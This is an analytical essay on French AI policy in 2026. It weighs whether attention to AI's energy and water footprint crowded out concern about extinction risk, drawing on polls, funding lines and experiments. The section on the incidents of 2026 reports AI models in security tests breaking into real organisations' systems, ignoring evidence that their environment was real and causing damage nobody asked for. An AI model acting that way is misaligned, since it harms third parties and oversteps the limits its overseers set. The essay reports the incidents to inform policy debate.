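Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours technological growth, told journalists that this was a classic technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience of it. The French responses partly support him, since 22 per cent of respondents never use AI and another 14.2 per cent use it less than a few times a month. But his explanation does not fit the youngest adults. Only 4.8 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 never use AI, yet 55.3 per cent of them want a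 pause, more than in any other age group.

### And the footprint?

None of the French results that Levy reports concerns energy, water or the climate, so they can't show whether people fear extinction more than they dislike data centres. Other surveys come closer but don't quite answer the question. Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois mais reste une "menace"* (2026) reports that most French people called AI a threat in June 2026, but "threat" could mean anything from job losses to water shortages. The same month, GZERO Media (2026) reported on another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries including France. Just over a third put AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of energy security. But energy security means having enough affordable power, and people can worry about that without caring how much of it AI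 uses.

Continental Europeans don't seem especially alarmed by AI's present harms in general. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 35 per cent of continental Europeans said AI was already harming society, compared with 46 per cent of Britons and 50 per cent of Americans. In France and four other countries, between 41 and 45 per cent had no firm view of AI's merits. The survey predates the September warnings. By mid-October, Puel (2026) wrote in *L'IA a gagné les marchés* of a great turn against AI in world opinion.

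Pollsters did ask Americans about both concerns. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten said their government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that most also considered it highly important to minimise environmental harm. If 80 per cent hold the first view and more than half hold the second, at least 30 per cent must hold both. But respondents could rate everything as important, while ministers have to set priorities within a budget.

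### The case for present harms

On 1 October, Clément Pouré argued against the extinction warnings in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in *NVO*, the magazine of the CGT union. In the introduction, he describes extinction by AI as a belief that research has "tirelessly refuted" and that allows the technology giants to steer democratic debate and influence regulation. In the headline, he adds that their bosses want people to be afraid. Neither the headline nor the introduction mentions the environment. This might be expected from a union whose members are more likely to lose a job to AI than to live beside a data centre.

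French academics had been making similar arguments for years. In *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia argued that there was no scientific basis for expecting machines to suddenly overtake humanity, and that technology companies had their own reasons for spreading the idea. The foreign-policy institute Ifri (2024) listed strategies used by participants in the AI debate, including diverting regulators' attention towards long-term risks and playing up the geopolitical threat to encourage investment. French supporters of a national AI industry may also use the second strategy.

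The introduction to *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (The Conversation, 2026), which the French site Numerama republished in October, takes extinction more seriously. It accepts that a very powerful AI could pursue its goals at the expense of human survival, or make biological weapons easier to produce, but suggests the most credible danger may be to society, through unemployment, disinformation and division, a list that also omits the environment.

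The environmental version of the argument is clearer in the work of Sasha Luccioni, who designed a flow chart on the need for AI with Anne-Laure Ligozat. In a 2023 talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, she called existential risk a distraction from AI's tangible effects, and discussed its carbon emissions alongside bias and the use of artists' work without their consent. She had figures for emissions of a kind that nobody can produce for extinction. With Ligozat and Sylvain Viguier, she had calculated that training BLOOM, an open language model, on the Jean Zay supercomputer emitted about 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 50 tonnes including idle machines and the manufacture of the equipment.

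Her figures also show that a harm can be measurable and certain but still small. Fifty tonnes is about what six French adults emit in a year. Anyone who argues for ranking the footprint first therefore also has to address its size.

Governments also have reason to act on present harms because identifiable people already bear them. Residents near the port of Marseille breathe the exhaust of ships that can't plug in to shore power, and the people of Fouju will live beside the site whether or not superintelligence is ever built. The French state can grant or refuse permits for data centres, but it has far less influence over what a laboratory in California trains. A minister could therefore believe that extinction is the graver danger and still spend more time on water and power lines.

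Some people who want stricter regulation also make a tactical argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on communicating AI risk, contends that prominent warnings of extinction have done little to increase public interest in AI regulation, partly because people avoid reminders of death, and recommends talking about concrete harms instead. The September polls complicate this a little, since many people evidently did take in the warning. However, telling a pollster that humanity is at risk takes little effort and is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

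### The reply from Pause IA and its allies

Pause IA, whose volunteers wrote the 2024 counter-report, wants its proposed pause to last until somebody knows how to make the most powerful systems safe. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) has focused on international limits. In September 2025 it helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The call lists present and future harms together, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, but the list does not include energy or water.

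The signatories' central point is that governments should act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". A prefect can still restrict a water-intensive data centre next summer, but proof that an AI system resists correction could arrive too late to act on.

French environmentalists should recognise this as the precautionary principle, which in the French constitution calls for provisional and proportionate measures. Environmental harm can be irreversible too, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and extinct species don't return. There is plenty of room to disagree about what is proportionate, and precaution could justify compulsory testing of advanced models long before it justified a worldwide halt.

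Pause IA's allies also deny that the warnings come only from companies. Yoshua Bengio is a university researcher, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement among its scientists about how likely a loss of control is, but does not dismiss the risk. Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown that future systems can escape control, but Pouré's word "refuted" is too strong, because nobody has ruled it out either.

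### How large the footprint would have to be

A rough calculation helps to compare the scale of the two risks. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. At the world's average carbon intensity, the electricity that data centres use causes about 216 million tonnes of emissions a year. If AI accounts for 15 per cent of that:

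- 216 million × 0.15 ≈ 32 million tonnes a year;
- 32 million ÷ 4,434 ≈ 7,300 deaths for each year of emissions.

With about 8.2 billion people in the world, an extinction risk of one in 1.1 million a year would cause the same expected number of deaths. Bressler's figure may be much too low because he counted only deaths from heat, not floods or hunger, but he also assumed a very warm century, which raises it. Even fifty times as many deaths would raise the threshold only to about one in 22,000. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent in a decade is over ten thousand times the original threshold.

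Sceptics have a good objection to this kind of arithmetic, which is that whoever imagines the largest disaster always wins, and nobody can tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of zero. A government that accepted every such calculation would spend its whole budget on remote catastrophes. But the result narrows the disagreement. People who rank the footprint first on grounds of scale have to believe that the chance of extinction is practically nil, not just low, a much stronger claim than saying the 10 per cent figure is made up.

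### What the incidents of 2026 add

Whether the chance is practically nil depends partly on how today's systems behave when they have real tools and goals. New evidence on this emerged in the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Sacchi and Buzzelli also mention an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

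These incidents matter more than Apollo Research's experiment of December 2024 because they affected real systems, whereas the experiment used a fictional scenario. Anthropic judged that its models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The models did damage that nobody had asked for, and the barrier meant to contain them failed because of an ordinary human mistake. Before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot said there was no evidence of a risk of AI escaping human control. That statement would be very hard to defend now.

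The incidents are still far from an extinction scenario. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models were carrying out an assigned task in the wrong place, not following a plan of their own, and people were able to stop them. A sceptic can reasonably treat the incidents as a cybersecurity problem and ask for better test procedures. Somebody worried about catastrophe will reply that recklessness in a much more capable system could be dangerous without any hidden plan. I think both are right, as far as the evidence goes.

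The incidents also make the usual division between present harm and possible catastrophe harder to maintain. A break-in at a real company is a present harm because it has a date and a victim, just as a polluted river does. It is also a small example of the failure that Pause IA fears on a larger scale.

### Who gains from the warnings

Pouré's suspicion of the companies has some basis. When a company warns that its product could end the world, it also advertises how powerful the product is. Leading laboratories might welcome a coordinated slowdown that kept their competitors behind, or licensing rules that only a rich company could afford to follow. A parliament that spends its time on superintelligence also has less time for wages, copyright or electricity.

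The theory does not fit all the people giving the warnings. Coxon left his job and criticised his employer, and a slowdown could reduce the value of shares held by the staff who ask for one. The industry is also divided. Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026), a guide to the dispute, lists Amodei among those who say AI could destroy humanity, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, dismisses these fears. Huang benefits if nobody slows down, and French investors in data centres benefit when officials describe low-carbon computing as good for the climate.

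Somebody profits from every position in this debate, so asking who gains can't settle which one is true. These interests are a good reason to want evidence from outside the companies, and that applies equally to a laboratory's tests of its own models and its figures for water use. About half of the French respondents thought the insiders' warnings were sincere and a quarter thought they were marketing, though a warning can be both.

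### Could one policy serve both aims?

A limit on total computing power comes closest to addressing both environmental harm and catastrophic risk. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, so a cap would restrain both their electricity use and the speed at which new abilities appear. The first question in the AFNOR specification is whether anyone needs the system at all, and Pause IA asks much the same question about superintelligence.

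More efficient training can reduce AI's environmental footprint, but it may be bad news for people worried about catastrophe. If engineers find a way to train a given model with a tenth of the electricity, the environmental gain is obvious, leaving aside any rebound in use. But the same discovery lets a laboratory train a far more capable model with the chips it already owns, and puts the most dangerous abilities of earlier models within reach of smaller groups.

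Several other policies would serve only one aim:

- a town hall that gives up its chatbot saves a little electricity but has no effect on the most advanced laboratories;
- a French moratorium on data centres would spare Fouju, but the training could move to Texas;
- moving a dangerous training run to a French nuclear-powered site would cut its emissions and leave it just as dangerous.

A pause on the largest training runs might not save much energy, because companies could use the idle chips to answer more requests. Campaigners who want both a pause and lower energy use would need to limit total computing capacity, not just training. That demand would be much harder to win, and it would conflict directly with the French investment plan.

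### Outside the two camps

Some French voices in the autumn did not fit either side. David Cormand, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned of "an existential risk for our civilisation and our democracy" in a debate reported by Poussart (2026) in *IA : « il y a un risque existentiel »*. He used the language of the extinction debate rather than the argument about electricity that might be expected from an ecologist. But the programme was about abuses of AI and the power of American and Chinese companies over states. A society can lose its democracy without anybody dying, so his phrase does not make him an ally of Pause IA on extinction.

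Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, is even harder to place in this debate. She studies how machines detect and imitate emotions, and has long been concerned about the hold that talking machines can have over their users. On 4 December 2026, in *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*, an interview presented by Jourdin (2026), she warned that without guardrails AI was heading towards major risks. The programme covered whether AI could escape its creators and become more intelligent than people, and who would hold power in a world dominated by AI. Her warning is conditional, and it leaves governments to decide which guardrails to build. It differs both from the gloomiest forecasts, which tend to treat disaster as likely whatever governments do, and from the view that the danger is a story spread by technology companies.

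## Did environmental concern take the place of catastrophic risk?

Environmental concern displaced catastrophic risk only if French officials would have paid more attention to catastrophic risk had they been less concerned about AI's use of electricity, water and materials. They talked more about AI's footprint than about extinction, but something else could explain both the greater attention to the footprint and the lesser attention to extinction.

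Critics of the extinction warnings make the reverse accusation, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum essay that disputes this, includes environmental impact among those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the accusation into steps: warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence, and the link between warnings and investment has a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. The claim that environmental concern displaced catastrophic risk in France also needs evidence for each of its steps.

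### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Environmental concern crowded out catastrophic risk | Official attention to catastrophic risk falls, or stops growing, as attention to the footprint rises. Money and staff go to one at the expense of the other. |
| Economic competition pushed both aside | Both get little money. Each does well where it helps French companies and badly where it would slow investment. |
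| Scepticism about extinction came first | French experts and officials dismiss extinction before AI's footprint becomes prominent, for reasons that have nothing to do with it. |
| The two concerns had separate publics and institutions | Different ministries, experts and campaigners deal with each, and a change in one hardly affects the other. |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, scepticism could explain why officials dismissed the risk of extinction, and competition could explain why they spent so little on the environment.

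### Scepticism was already there

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published his book against the idea of a runaway machine intelligence in 2017, when the Shift Project was only starting its work on digital technology and hardly anyone in government was discussing AI's environmental footprint. Yann LeCun, who sat on the AI Commission, rejects fears of extinction on technical grounds, arguing that language models are far from human intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The Commission called extinction hypothetical without citing the environment as a reason, and it gave the environment only two pages.

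French officials had also never paid much attention to catastrophic risk, so environmental concern had little to displace. The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank funded by companies, was among those who tried to change this, with recommendations on "safe and trustworthy" AI in April 2023. In a later note, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the institute complained that Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced AI safety institutes by the end of 2023 and that France was behind. It wanted an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step towards a national authority. The Commission opposed a single authority because it preferred to rely on the regulators of each sector, and environmental concern played no visible part in that decision.

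Official interest in AI's dangers rose in the autumn of 2026, which weakens one possible defence of the displacement claim, that concern about the footprint kept interest in catastrophic risk from growing later. That autumn is a fair test because the new extinction warnings coincided with the legal challenges at Fouju and the Senate's report on AI's footprint. On 14 October, President Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI, which he now ranks with nuclear matters and space, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026). He also invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists to a meeting on AI security at the Élysée on 9 November, according to *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Intelligence Online, 2026).

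It is less clear which dangers interested him. The French word *sécurité* covers both protection against attackers and the prevention of dangerous behaviour, and a defence council seems more likely to discuss cyberattacks than a model that resists correction. Loupia adds that companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session almost two years after the European Union's deadline. Parliament can be slow to deal with a risk for reasons other than environmental concern.

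### Inesia and its remit

France created its evaluation institute, Inesia, in early 2025, just before the summit where it launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI. Inesia's four members are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Inria, PEReN, and the national metrology laboratory LNE. According to LNE (2025), the general secretariat for defence and national security leads the institute jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including robots and software for processing language and images. Inesia is not a separate legal entity, so its members' staff do its work.

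Much of Inesia's work will have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, Inria's interview with Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, describes Inesia as France's contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes, but with a broader scope that includes systems that are neither generative nor advanced. Inesia will supply tests for articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which set requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and medical devices. It can also test the most capable models, whose developers have special duties under article 55.

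Ecolab, ADEME and Arcep, not Inesia, do most of the state's work on AI's environmental footprint, so closing Ecolab's frugal AI programme would not give Inesia more engineers. French leadership in sustainable AI is one of the four aims of the ecology ministry's *Feuille de route Numérique et Intelligence Artificielle*.

PEReN is an exception, because it belongs to Inesia and also measured models' electricity use for Arcep. Its engineers can't test for dangerous behaviour while they are measuring electricity use, so the two concerns do compete for their time, but on a very small scale.

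The groups campaigning on AI's environmental footprint and on catastrophic risk are also mostly separate. La Quadrature du Net campaigns against data centres, and CeSIA campaigns for limits on dangerous AI. But the Pause IA volunteers took up both concerns in their counter-report, so people who worry about one can also worry about the other.

### Where the money went

The government has announced several lines of funding that bear on one concern or the other:

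| Public funding | Amount | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Frugal AI demonstrators for local authorities | €18.7m | Footprint |
| Two frugal AI research projects | €10.7m | Footprint |
| Research on eco-responsible digital technology, June 2026 | €25m | Footprint of all digital technology |
| Evaluation and security of models, January 2025 | €36m | Safety in general |
| Inria's research programme on evaluating AI, September 2026 | €13.5m | Safety and reliability |
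| Additional money for AI development, June 2026 | €655m | Neither |

*Lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, 2026) describes the €25 million programme, and *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (LaLIST, 2026) describes the €13.5 million one.

The funding lines for the footprint add up to €54.4 million and those for safety to €49.5 million, but both totals may be too high. The footprint total includes €25 million that covers all digital technology, and without it the total is €29.4 million. The safety total would be €36 million if the €13.5 million overlaps with the €36 million, which it may, since both belong to the state investment plan France 2030. Either way, the sums are of similar size, and the government added the safety lines while it was also spending more on the footprint. This is hard to reconcile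 with the idea that funding for one displaced funding for the other.

In June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a further €655 million for AI, about 12 times the total for the footprint and 13 times the total for safety. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that the money would support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors. By France 2030's own count, AI had already received €3.3 billion from the plan across nearly 700 projects.

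Even the economic priority does not guarantee that money will be budgeted or spent. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, points out that the 2027 budget bill has no article on AI and that the €655 million does not clearly appear in it. According to the Cour des comptes, by the end of June 2025 the state had used 35 per cent of the money for the second phase of its AI strategy, and a smaller share of the budgets for frugal AI demonstrators and model evaluation.

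The court names five critical challenges that AI policy has not covered well enough: training, business adoption, data, electronic components and the use of AI in public services. It lists security and frugality among the successes to build on. It thinks France's most serious omissions are economic and administrative, though it doesn't consider security or frugality unimportant.

Officials also tend to justify both concerns by their contribution to growth. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) presents Inesia as a way to create trust, so that French people can "tame" AI. The CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* opens with sovereignty and industrial competitiveness before promising AI that is "more sober, safer and fairer". The programme will distribute €73 million over six years, according to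 the CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). PEPR IA lists frugal AI and trustworthy AI as separate themes with projects already under way, so researchers in both fields draw on the same budget and neither field has displaced the other.

According to the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, France 2030 must devote half of its spending to decarbonising the economy and excludes projects that would harm the environment. A company applying for an AI grant therefore has a reason to write about energy and no similar reason to write about losing control of its system. This incentive probably explains some of the environmental language in French AI policy, and would do so even if every official involved thought extinction was a serious danger.

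### Does one worry reduce another?

Starting to worry about one danger of AI could also make a person worry less about the others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

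Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, and another about benefits. The control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to produce these texts by rewriting real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

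The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
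| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about 7 per cent of the scale's range in the first study. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

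Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the accusation campaigners usually make, that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, but the French claim is the reverse. To test that claim, researchers would have to show people articles about AI's electricity and water use and then measure their concern about extinction. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name are bias, misinformation and job losses, so their result may not apply to the environmental footprint. Their participants were also American and British and answered soon after reading a handful of headlines, whereas French citizens and officials have heard about digital sobriety for years.

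The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about a new threat reduces concern about existing ones. An early study of farmers in Argentina seemed to support this, since their worry about political risks fell as their worry about the climate rose.

Covid-19 provided a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that people who became more worried about Covid tended to become more worried about the climate too. But public attention to the climate, which they measured partly through Twitter posts, fell.

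The difference between worry and attention matters for France because officials can worry about two dangers at once but have limited time to discuss them. Crowding out is most plausible when an agenda is full, and the Paris summit had only two days of sessions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a related point that the Zurich study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

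Even at the summit, though, only part of the time taken from safety went to the environment, and much of the rest went to investment and the adoption of AI. Anne Bouverot's stated reasons for moving safety down the agenda did not depend on concern about data centres' electricity use.

Counting newspaper articles or policy documents could provide a better test, but a fall in extinction's share of AI coverage would not be enough to show displacement. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI in one year, 10 of them about extinction, and 300 two years later, 15 of them about extinction. It has published 50 per cent more articles on extinction, even though their share has halved from 10 to 5 per cent. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that extinction received less coverage than it would have without the environmental stories, perhaps by looking at weeks when news about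 a data centre happened to break.

Campaigners might also deliberately shift attention away from catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which includes a test of messages on 1,063 people, recommends emphasising nearer harms, mainly lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. A group with only one press officer that followed this advice would talk less about extinction, but it could also talk less about the environment.

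### Britain, Germany and the United States

In 2023 Britain had a legally binding target of net-zero emissions and wanted AI investment as much as France did. Its government still organised the Bletchley Park summit around catastrophic risk. It also gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, about three times as much as France's later budget line for evaluating models. Neither strong climate policy nor economic ambition, therefore, necessarily displaces concern about catastrophic risk. Britain is an imperfect test, however, because its ministers said relatively little about AI's environmental footprint.

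Britain also had its own experts on extinction risk. Google DeepMind is in London, and its founders had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years. Oxford University had opened its Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Cambridge University had opened a centre for the study of existential risk in 2012. A British minister who wanted advice on extinction could easily find somebody who had spent a career studying it. French ministers could get advice on electricity from ADEME and the Shift Project, but they were more likely to hear about extinction from LeCun. This difference supports the explanations based on scepticism and institutions.

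Britain then moved closer to France's approach without becoming more worried about AI's footprint. In January 2025 the government published a plan to expand AI and build data centres faster, and a month later it dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. It cited economic growth and national security as reasons for these decisions.

Germany fits the displacement claim a little better. Its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets binding requirements for data centres, and in the September 2026 poll Germans were clearly less worried than the French about AI destroying humanity. But averages for two countries can't show that one attitude caused the other. France has also debated digital sobriety for years, yet the French were about as worried about extinction as the British.

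In the United States, opposition to data centres and fear of extinction from AI, which pollsters had found in September, were both prominent in the autumn of 2026. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) reports that they sided against data centres almost everywhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

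If these concerns competed strongly for public attention, one of them should have faded. They may even have helped each other. For example, someone who fears superintelligence can't vote on which models a laboratory trains, but may be able to vote against a nearby data centre. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that different fears about AI usually add to each other, though it accepts that one sometimes distracts from another.

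The ballots are weaker evidence than they look, because such measures mostly appear where opponents are already organised. Many voters may also have been thinking about their electricity bills rather than the climate or AI. Nobody has established from the results that the people who voted against data centres also feared extinction.

The American government is a clearer counterexample. When Vice-President JD Vance dismissed AI safety at the Paris summit, his administration had just begun to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, so it had no environmental agenda that could replace safety.
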